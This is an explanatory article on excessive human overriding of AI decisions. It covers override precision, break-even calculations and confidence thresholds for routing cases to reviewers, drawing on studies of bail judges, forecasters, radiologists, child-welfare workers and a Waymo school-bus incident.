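# Reducing excessive human overrides of AI: intervention thresholds, accuracy displays and recorded reasons

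## What over-intervention is and how review of AI decisions works

Organisations that let an AI system make decisions often have a person review those decisions. The reviewer either accepts the system's output or overrides it by replacing, changing or blocking it. Review is meant to catch the AI's mistakes, but reviewers can also undo correct decisions. Over-intervention means overriding so often, or so unselectively, that fewer overrides would have given better results.

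A wrong override of this kind happened in Austin, Texas, just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A driverless car operated by Waymo stopped, as Texas law requires, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car's software then queried a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. These details come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

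The car was right and the person was wrong in this case, but that doesn't show that Waymo's cars would do better around school buses without people. Austin's school district had reported several Waymo cars passing stopped buses that school year, and in December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a further query into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Over-intervention is a claim about many cases, so establishing it requires counting them.

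### The four outcomes of a review

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output right** | Right result | Harmful override |
| **AI output wrong** | Missed error | Helpful override, if the replacement is right |

The Austin case belongs in the top right cell. The condition in the bottom right cell matters for decisions more complicated than yes or no, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong sales forecast may replace it with another wrong one.

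A fairly good reviewer can still lower accuracy. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and the reviewer overrides 40% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. That makes 40 helpful overrides and 45 harmful ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. Override precision, the share of overrides that are helpful, is 40 out of 85, or 47%. If the AI were right in only 800 cases, the same reviewer with the same override rates would make 80 helpful overrides and 40 harmful ones, and accuracy would rise from 80% to 84%. Whether someone overrides too much therefore depends on the AI as well as on the person.

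Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found something similar in an experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, though the researchers had prepared them by hand. People with a low opinion of AI rejected more of the figures, including more of the correct ones, but were still more accurate overall. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, and it is sensible to override an AI freely when it makes that many errors.

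Beck and colleagues use "overcorrection" for the share of right AI outputs that reviewers reject and "undercorrection" for the share of wrong ones they accept. Other researchers usually call these "under-reliance" and "over-reliance". In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that recording only whether the AI was right and whether the reviewer accepted its output leaves out what the reviewer thought before seeing it. Someone who accepts a right output may have trusted the AI or may have reached the same answer alone.

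That gap can distort a headline figure. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 West Point cadets and 702 young members of the public identify aircraft, receive advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and then keep or change their answer. On the easier rounds with AI advice, they count both groups as rejecting correct advice about 45% of the time, and as following wrong advice 3.9% of the time (cadets) or 9.0% (public). The large difference between these rates may not reflect distrust of the AI, because "rejecting" here means not switching, and a person may keep a first answer because they are confident in it. Kahn and colleagues also say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, yet their 516 cadet rounds are close to the 524 or so expected for all the easy rounds with AI advice. The 45% may well include people who were right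 from the start and had no reason to switch.

### Over-intervention, over-asking and over-acceptance

People often confuse over-intervention with two other failures. Over-acceptance means approving outputs that the reviewer should have changed or blocked. Over-asking means sending a person more cases than human review can improve, and it is a fault in how the system routes cases, regardless of how the person handles them. For example, a reviewer who correctly approves 500 correct outputs in a day has made no mistakes but has spent the day on reviews that improved nothing.

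Over-intervention and over-acceptance can occur together. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged sentences with various kinds of AI help. Even with the most effective help, they were only 84 to 86% accurate on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, so they rejected some correct answers. Showing them the AI's full output without its confidence also made them follow it when it was wrong.

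Asking for human review too often can lead to either over-acceptance or over-intervention. If the AI is usually right, a reviewer who sees everything is looking for rare errors. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a classic finding for medical images: when targets are rare, people miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms. For a reviewer of AI outputs, that would mean over-acceptance. In other experiments, people became readier to see a target as targets grew scarce, and *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that the direction can depend on whether people learn after each case if they were right. Expertise may also matter. In the X-ray experiment of *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became less ready to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices became more ready. None of these people were checking an AI's decisions,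 so applying the findings to AI review is an inference, though a natural one.

Hospitals offer a closer comparison, because their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions, and a doctor who dismisses a warning is overriding the system. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two university hospitals in which doctors overrode 1,183 of 1,302 drug-allergy alerts. The alerts were unspecific and many of the overrides may have been right, so the figure alone doesn't show over-intervention. But doctors may come to dismiss good alerts along with the rest. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) set out two ways this could happen: the amount of work and alerts overwhelms people, or repetition of the same alert makes them less responsive to it. A 2026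 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more, than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-report and looked at a single point in time, so it can't establish cause and effect.

A remedy for one kind of review failure can make another worse. Beck and colleagues asked half of their participants to supply the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. This small extra task reduced overcorrection but increased undercorrection, so reviewers made fewer harmful overrides but let more errors through. Accuracy was 68% with the task and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took.

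### How organisations arrange the review

In the simplest arrangement, a reviewer sees every case, as Beck and colleagues' participants did. The reviewer then has a chance to catch every error, but could also harmfully override any correct output, and reviewing every case uses up attention fast. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on AI systems that write software, points out that review capacity does not grow just because machines produce more code.

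Other systems, like the Waymo car, send a person only the cases they flag, usually those where the AI is least sure. The flagged cases are more likely to contain errors, but flagging doesn't make the person good at finding them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 low-confidence items, 76 of which the AI had got wrong. Showing them the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI had right. On the items it had wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant, and people adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not.

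A third kind of reviewer receives no prompts and can step in at will, like a supervisor watching a process run. Kahn and colleagues give a military example. In 1988 the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, who were free to overrule the system and were under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Letting reviewers step in at will avoids over-asking, but it makes measurement harder because when a reviewer does nothing, no one can tell from the log whether they approved or weren't paying attention.

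Under any arrangement, the reviewer may be unable to do the job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes reviewers who see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work or lack the authority to stop it. The laboratory evidence covers a narrower range of conditions. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 20 of the 22 used novices, so these conditions differ from those of a professional reviewer who starts from the AI's output.

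### Why people override good outputs

The best-known explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of it. Participants forecast how well real MBA students had done, or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kind of information. Some participants first saw how the model's forecasts compared with the true results, some saw how a human's compared (their own, in most of the studies), and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus.

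The model was more accurate than people in every study, with human errors 15 to 29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90 to 97% larger on the airline task. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 people who watched both forecasters, 610 had seen the model do better. Even this group chose the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies. People trusted the model less after seeing its mistakes, but human mistakes mostly did not have this effect. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen neither forecaster and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. Watching their own errors barely changed people's confidence in themselves.

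It is less clear how far this applies to review, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made one choice for everything that followed, while a reviewer decides case by case. Beck and colleagues tested something closer to review. They made the first three AI figures either all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful effect on how people treated the next seven. Aversion is also not universal. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers' responses to AI and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, with wide differences between settings.

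People also give their own information too much weight. In one of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, a looser standard for a "correct" forecast made participants more confident in themselves and less willing to use the model, though their confidence in the model did not change. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for control and the belief that human experts have unique knowledge among the causes of aversion. Experts do sometimes know something the AI lacks, but reviewers can also lack the knowledge to judge a correct result. One of Beck and colleagues' figures was correct, but seeing why took specialist knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants handled it properly.

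Long inspection may also lead reviewers to see errors that aren't there. Beck and colleagues cautiously suggest this explanation because participants in their study who spent longer on the task caught more real errors but also rejected more correct figures. It is the least secure of the explanations, since caution about uncertain cases would produce the same result.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes over-intervention mainly to reviewers' need to feel useful. It says that people who are legally and ethically responsible for a decision feel wrong merely rubber-stamping it, even when that would give the best results. This is plausible for anyone whose job is to check things, but the article presents it as the psychologists' own view and cites no direct test.

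### Where the three remedies act

An intervention threshold sends a case to a reviewer only when the AI's confidence is low enough or the risk is high enough. An accuracy display shows the reviewer, while they are deciding, how often the AI has been right in the past, and therefore that it has sometimes been wrong. If the reviewer chooses to override the AI, a reason requirement makes them record why before the override takes effect.

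## Finding out whether overrides do harm

The override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers change or block, is easy to calculate from a log, but it doesn't show whether the changes help. A reviewer who overrides 20% of outputs could be fixing errors nearly every time or making good outputs worse nearly every time. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges who could overrule a risk-scoring algorithm and found no statistically significant relationship between how often a judge overrode the algorithm and how well the judge did.

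To find out whether overriding does harm, someone has to count the helpful and harmful overrides separately.

### Override precision and the break-even point

Take a two-way decision, such as approving or refusing a payment. If the AI is wrong, reversing it must give the right answer, so every override is either helpful or harmful. Each helpful override adds one right result and each harmful one removes one. Compared with leaving the AI alone, the number of right results therefore changes by:

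helpful overrides − harmful overrides

The net effect of overrides is positive only if more than half of them are helpful, so the break-even override precision is 50%. Cases where the reviewer accepts the AI's answer don't count towards it, because the final result is the same as the AI's.

The 50% figure assumes that both kinds of error cost the same. If they don't, let B be the cost of the error that a helpful override prevents and C the cost of the error that a harmful override creates. With precision p, the average gain per override is p × B − (1 − p) × C, which is above zero when:

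p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that letting a fraudulent payment through costs $900 and blocking an honest one costs $100. A reviewer who blocks payments that the AI had passed comes out ahead if more than 10% of those blocks are right. A reviewer who releases payments that the AI had blocked needs to be right more than 90% of the time. It makes sense, then, to work out precision separately for each direction of override, since a pooled figure of 50% could combine very profitable blocks with ruinous releases. (The same costs also help decide when to ask a reviewer at all, which is a separate calculation.)

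With more than two possible answers, some overrides replace one wrong answer with another. These don't change accuracy but still count toward the total number of overrides. If they make up 20% of overrides, at least half of the other 80% must be helpful to avoid lowering accuracy, so the break-even precision is 40%.

In a hypothetical example, an AI decides 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and gets 900 right. All errors are equally harmful. Reviewers override 100 of its right answers and 50 of its wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. The table compares this result with two ways of reducing overrides.

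| | Harmful overrides | Helpful overrides | Override precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | – | 90% |
| Reviewers now | 100 | 50 | 33% | 85% |
| All overrides cut evenly by two thirds | about 33 | about 17 | 33% | about 88% |
| Selective cut | 20 | 40 | 67% | 92% |

The even cut recovers most of the loss, but however far it goes, two in three of the remaining overrides are still harmful. The best it can reach is therefore 90%, the AI's result when nobody overrides it. The selective cut gives better results even though it leaves more overrides in place (60 against 50). So a remedy that only makes overrides rarer can limit the damage, but it must make them more selective for the person and the AI together to beat the AI alone.

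The more accurate the AI is, the more selective reviewers need to be. If the AI's accuracy is a, reviewers break even when they are a / (1 − a) times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. At 90% accuracy, that is nine times as likely. The reviewers in the example override 50% of wrong outputs and 11% of right ones, a ratio of only 4.5. That would be enough at 80% accuracy, where the break-even ratio is 4, but at 99% accuracy they would need a ratio of 99.

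### Working out who was right

Counting overrides this way requires the AI's original output, the reviewer's replacement and the right answer for each override, so it is impossible if the system stores only the final decision. Finding out whether overriding helps or harms on balance doesn't require checking the cases where reviewers accepted the AI's output. Checking those cases shows how many errors the reviewers miss.

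Small samples can mislead. If 50 of 150 overrides are helpful, the 95% confidence interval for the helpful share is about 26% to 41%, entirely below 50%. If 10 of 30 are helpful, the interval is about 17% to 50%, so overrides might help as often as they do harm.

In some tasks, such as sales forecasting, the right answer becomes known without further investigation. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food manufacturer, a pharmaceutical company and a maker of cleaning products. Statistical software produced the forecasts and staff could adjust them. On average staff adjusted 75%, but the rate ranged from about 8% at the retailer, where four people handled over 26,000 forecasts each week, to 91% at the food manufacturer.

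An adjustment helps if it brings the forecast closer to actual sales. To do that, it has to go in the right direction and be less than twice as large as the correction needed. In Fildes and Goodwin's example of a harmful adjustment, the software forecasts 600 units, someone raises this to 650, and actual sales are 580, so the error grows from 20 units to 70.

With the retailer excluded, adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points, a modest gain for a lot of work. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) report in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Small adjustments achieved little and often did damage, while large ones helped more, probably because people risked a big change only when they had solid information. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction,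 which Fildes and Goodwin put down to optimism. They calculate that the improvement would have been over 20 points if staff had been allowed to adjust only downwards. This rule was picked with hindsight, and they call such a ban unrealistic for most companies, but the calculation gives an idea of how much accuracy was lost to poorly chosen adjustments.

At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but the forecasters were often estimating the stock needed to almost never run out, not the most likely level of sales. Before counting an override as harmful, it is worth checking that the reviewer and the AI were estimating the same thing.

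In medicine the right answer is often unavailable, because many conditions visible on a chest X-ray have no definitive test. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) therefore relied on a panel of five experienced chest specialists, who assessed 324 past patients. A condition counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. Separately, 227 professional radiologists each gave probabilities for some of these patients. They sometimes saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both, and sometimes neither. The AI used only the X-ray.

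The AI matched the panel better than 78% of the radiologists did, so most of them would have done better by copying it. An optimal combination of its predictions and theirs would have done better still. But showing radiologists the AI's probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their assessments moved noticeably towards those probabilities. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was unsure. Giving them the clinical history did improve their accuracy on average.

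Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model in which a radiologist's final belief, in log-odds, is b times the evidence from the AI plus d times the radiologist's own belief. An ideal reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated it as an independent second opinion even though both readings came from the same image. For example, a radiologist might notice a faint shadow, decide it is harmless, and then see that the AI puts the chance of disease at 40%. The AI may be responding to the same shadow, in which case a radiologist who treats the 40% as new evidence counts the shadow twice.

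The experiment bears only indirectly on overriding. The radiologists gave their own assessments rather than approving or reversing an AI decision, and the harm in the uncertain cases came from moving towards the AI, which is closer to over-acceptance. The findings also depend on the panel being right, although they held up under several other definitions of the correct answer.

Fact-checking offers a clearer case of harmful overriding. Moehring, interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), described an experiment in which fact-checkers could see how likely an AI thought each statement was to be true. Where the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes went against it when it put the chance that a statement was true at 95%. If that 95% is accurate, a fact-checker has to be 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as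 a right one to break even. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) attributes the problem mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement, and less to a low opinion of the AI. In the radiology experiment, according to Moehring, the cause was almost entirely a low opinion of the AI. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because information about the AI's accuracy does not directly correct what reviewers believe about their own.

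### When an override hides the outcome

Some overrides make it impossible to observe whether they were right. Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores this risk and recommends release or detention. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, judges overrode 18% of its recommendations (12% of those for release and 54% of those for detention).

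A court can see the outcome of an override when the judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained. But if the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, the court can't learn whether that person would have missed a court date. The same problem arises when a reviewer refuses a loan or blocks a payment. Best-case and worst-case assumptions about the missing outcomes give a range too wide to be useful. Angelova and colleagues calculate that under such assumptions, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

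Their way around this relies on how the court assigns cases. Which judge a defendant gets depends on who is on shift, and within a given shift and period it is close to random, so different judges see much the same mix of people. The method then has four steps:

1. Take all defendants whose risk score is below some cutoff. Some judges release nearly all of them and others release fewer.
2. Plot each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the share of defendants the judge released. Draw a line through the points and extend it to 100%. The line's height there estimates how much misconduct there would have been if all these defendants had gone free, including those whom judges detained.
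3. Repeat this for other cutoffs, to estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at any release rate.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who releases 80% of defendants competes with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores.

Judges may override the algorithm just because they prefer to release more people, or fewer. The last step holds the release rate equal so that this preference doesn't affect the comparison, which then measures only how well the judges and the algorithm each pick whom to release.

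Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, but this estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. It is also uncertain whether the judges detained people who were safer than those they released. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. The second figure has a standard error of one percentage point, so the difference could be noise.

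The main finding is more robust. It depends on extending the line correctly, but at least 87% of judges still fall below the algorithm if the line is extended only as far as the most lenient judge, with the worst and best cases allowed for beyond that. Judges may also care more about preventing serious crimes than missed court dates, but weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society still puts 91% of them below the algorithm. The weaker judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness, since judges who did better on accuracy tended to do better on fairness too.

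The method can't count helpful and harmful overrides one by one, and it can't reliably grade an individual judge because the estimate for each judge is too noisy. Still, the differences between judges weren't just luck. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate in early cases was one point above the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points above it in later cases.

The better and worse judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

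### What reviewers know and the AI does not

The best reason to allow overrides is that reviewers may have private information, meaning facts that the AI lacks. A study of a child-welfare hotline shows how valuable such information can be. When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports possible abuse or neglect, a hotline worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given workers a risk score from 1 to 20 based on government records. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, workers need a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigation.

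Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault was feeding the tool wrong values, often zeros where there should have been a record, so some of its scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

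Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examined whether these overrides were right in a longer paper with the same main title. When the displayed score was too low, workers sent the case for investigation more often than cases with the same true score and no error, at about 1.7 times the odds. They would have missed such cases if they had trusted the screen. Once investigated, these cases were also more likely to end with the family receiving services or an old case reopening, at about 2.8 times the odds, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

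Some caution is warranted. The fault didn't affect cases at random, so the affected cases may have been unusual in ways that the true score doesn't capture. Most of the errors were small. Outcomes are again missing for every case that workers closed without investigation, and Fogliato and colleagues did not test whether workers and tool together were more accurate than a correctly working tool alone. Workers may also have accepted the tool's recommendations too readily. When it wrongly required a supervisor's approval to close a case, they investigated more of those cases, and fewer of the investigations seem to have produced results, though there were only 41 such cases.

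Even so, it is fairly clear why these workers had a better chance than the bail judges. They had heard the call, and they could open the underlying records, which still held the correct values the tool was missing. The judges made most of their decisions before the hearing, from a written report that contained everything the algorithm used and only some additional details. A person with correct inputs can also catch the sort of mistake an AI makes when its inputs are broken.

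Overrides may also serve aims other than accuracy. If the child-welfare tool had decided alone while sending the same share of cases for investigation, it would have selected 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases. When workers decided, the figures were 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 15.

People with private information don't necessarily use it well. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong suspected that people mostly take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

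Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units, a manager guesses 140, and the manager always goes halfway, to 120. If the manager guessed 140 because of a promotion that the algorithm has no data on, 140 is the better forecast and the manager has changed too little. If the manager knows nothing extra, the algorithm's 100 is probably better and the manager has changed too much. Telling this manager to override less would reduce the second error but make the first worse.

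In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average in this way, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which factors the algorithm considered reduced the error by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it worked. Presumably this helped them see when they had something to add. A third experiment reduced the error by 34% by steering participants away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information. The effects may not be the same size for professional reviewers as for participants in an online task. But the remedy is selective, as the 1,000-case example suggests it should be.

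*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) points in a similar direction. It models a person who has private information and combines it imperfectly with an AI's recommendation. One of the main factors in whether the AI helps is how much it adds to what the person already knows. It is therefore useful for auditors to record whether the reviewer had information that the AI lacked in each override. If precision is high when reviewers had such information and low when they didn't, the overrides to discourage are those made without it.

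### People working with strong language models

The AI systems in the studies above produce a score, a forecast or a yes-or-no recommendation, but a language model may produce a whole report, and a person can improve one paragraph while ruining another. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives some idea of the overall effect. In a randomised experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results on a seven-point scale. For tasks involving only analysis and writing, Merali also had the models' unaided answers graded.

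People working without AI averaged 3.52 on these tasks. With AI they averaged about 4.3, whether the model was weak or strong. Larger models, however, gave much better answers on their own. The weaker models scored roughly 3.3 to 3.7 alone, so people improved on their answers. The strongest scored about 5 to 6 alone, so human involvement made the work worse. The break-even ratio predicts this pattern, because users have to be more discerning as the AI gets better, and these users apparently weren't discerning enough.

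The grades alone don't establish Merali's conclusion that participants actively degraded the strong models' work, though it may be right. Participants chatted with a model and then submitted their own work, rather than reviewing a finished answer, and their questions may have led the model to give weaker answers than Merali's did. They were also paid a fixed fee per task, which rewards speed, although a grade of 5 or more doubled the fee and gave them a good reason to leave excellent work alone. The ceiling isn't universal either. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators (Merali 2024, a paper with the same main title), people's grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model they worked with.

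An organisation can find out whether its own staff's overrides do harm by keeping both the model's draft and the version the person finally approves, and having someone grade the two without knowing which is which. If the drafts get higher grades, comparing them with the approved versions will show which edits made the text worse.

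## Setting the confidence level at which a reviewer is asked

Because reviewers can't spoil a correct output that they never see, an intervention threshold prevents all harmful overrides above the chosen confidence level. It prevents the helpful ones there too, so it matters a good deal where the threshold lies. Setting it takes five steps:

1. Get a confidence score for each of the AI's outputs.
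2. Check that the score is calibrated, using held-out cases (cases with known answers that played no part in building the AI).
3. Put a cost on an error and a cost on a review.
4. Calculate the threshold from these costs and the reviewer's accuracy.
5. Count the held-out cases below the threshold to estimate how many the reviewers will get.

It is easiest to start with the calculation, because it shows how good the score and the cost estimates need to be.

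### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the AI's output is right, L the cost of an error that goes through, and c the cost of one review. Accepting the output without review has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, asking costs c and nothing else. Asking is cheaper when c < (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to:

ask when p < 1 − c / L

If an error costs $100 and a review that would prevent it costs $5, the threshold is 95%. At 90% confidence, the expected cost of an error is $10, so the review is worth paying for. At 97%, the expected cost is $3, which is less than the price of the review.

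The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%, and if it costs 50 times as much, the threshold is 98%. Researchers often call this kind of comparison Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost if the confidence score is perfectly calibrated.

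### When the reviewer can be wrong

The basic rule assumes a reviewer who never errs. Let q be the share of such cases that the reviewer gets right. Asking now costs c for the review plus (1 − q) × L for the reviewer's own errors, so it is cheaper than accepting when c + (1 − q) × L < (1 − p) × L. That gives:

ask when p < q − c / L

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the same formula for a small language model that can hand a task to a stronger but fallible one. The algebra is the same when a person replaces the stronger model.

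With the same costs as before and a reviewer who is right 85% of the time, the threshold drops from 95% to 80%.

| AI's probability of being right | Expected cost of accepting | Cost of asking a perfect reviewer | Expected cost of asking a reviewer who is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 97% | 3 | 5 | 20 |

When the AI's confidence is between 80% and 95%, the drawbacks of asking this reviewer outweigh the benefits. An organisation that sets its threshold as if the reviewer were perfect will ask for review of every case in that range when it should not, however conscientious the reviewer is.

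The reviewer's accuracy, q, has to be measured on the cases that make the AI unsure, because someone who is right on 95% of all cases may be right on far fewer of these hard ones. It should also be measured while reviewers can see the AI's output, because seeing it changes their answers. In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, radiologists became less accurate when they saw a prediction that the AI was unsure about, which is the kind a threshold sends to people.

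For yes-or-no decisions, a log of overrides can supply the figures directly. If the reviewer overrides a share h of wrong outputs and a share f of right ones, sending a case produces a helpful override with probability (1 − p) × h and a harmful one with probability p × f. Asking is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × h − p × f > c / L

Take the reviewer from the earlier example, who overrides 40% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. If a review costs a twentieth as much as an error, it is worth asking this person only when the AI's probability of being right is below about 78%. Even if reviews were free, the limit would be about 89%, this reviewer's break-even point. (This treats h and f as the same at every confidence level. It is safer to measure them on cases near the threshold.)

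### Setting the costs

The two kinds of error in a yes-or-no decision often have very different costs, and each then needs its own threshold. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an AI that uses weather and river-flow data to judge whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. The paper uses illustrative costs of 100 for missing a dangerous day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert's review. Under the basic rule, assuming a perfect reviewer, a day the AI calls safe goes to review if the AI's confidence is below 99%, but a day it calls dangerous goes to review only if its confidence is below 67%.

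When Yu and colleagues raised the cost assigned to a miss from 1 to 500, the share of days their system sent to experts rose from 1.7% to 44.0%. Expert review cost slightly more than using the AI without review when the miss cost was 5, but 78.4% less when it was 100.

Most of that saving did not need reviewers, though. Yu and colleagues also tried an AI without reviewers, changing its cutoff so that it called a day dangerous on weaker evidence. This cost 0.596 per day, compared with 0.567 for their review system with perfect reviewers. With simulated reviewers who were right 70% of the time, the review system cost 1.563, even though it allowed for their mistakes. Adjusting the AI's own cutoff to the costs therefore makes sense before paying anyone to check its decisions.

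When errors are more serious, reviewers also need to be more accurate. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive. Because misses were so serious in the river example, the system sent reviewers many days on which the AI was probably right, and the AI's accuracy on those days was 93.05%. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. An organisation might still accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer misses, but it should make that choice knowingly.

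Deciding how much an error matters is partly a value judgement, and it isn't obvious who should make it. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe medicines, most of them from a single university-associated hospital system. Of these, 67.4% would not permit AI to prescribe unless it used calibrated scores to pass low-confidence cases to a clinician. No single party received a majority when the clinicians were asked who should set the threshold, and only 5.3% chose AI companies.

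If people can't agree on a cost, they can use an accuracy target instead. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a system in which one AI judge passes uncertain items to a stronger one. Its developers choose the cheapest threshold that meets the target on a small set of labelled items, and if none does, every item goes to the stronger judge. A threshold can also be chosen by calculating the total cost at each possible setting on labelled cases and picking the lowest. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) does this for errors costing between 0.5 and 20 times as much as a handover. At the low end, the cheapest policy was to accept everything. This method can work with a badly calibrated score as long as higher scores go with fewer errors, but the robot paper's version includes only a fixed cost for handing over and ignores mistakes made afterwards.

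### Estimating the workload

Applying a candidate threshold to held-out cases shows how much review work it will create. Suppose an AI gives calibrated confidence on 1,000 held-out cases. It is above 95% confident on 600 cases and right on 98% of them, between 80% and 95% confident on 250 and right on 88%, and less than 80% confident on 150 and right on 60%. An error again costs 100 and a review costs 5.

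| Policy | Cases sent to review | Total cost with a perfect reviewer | Total cost with a reviewer who is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about nothing | 0 | 10,200 | 10,200 |
| Ask below 80% | 150 | 4,950 | 7,200 |
| Ask below 95% | 400 | 3,200 | 9,200 |
| Ask about everything | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |

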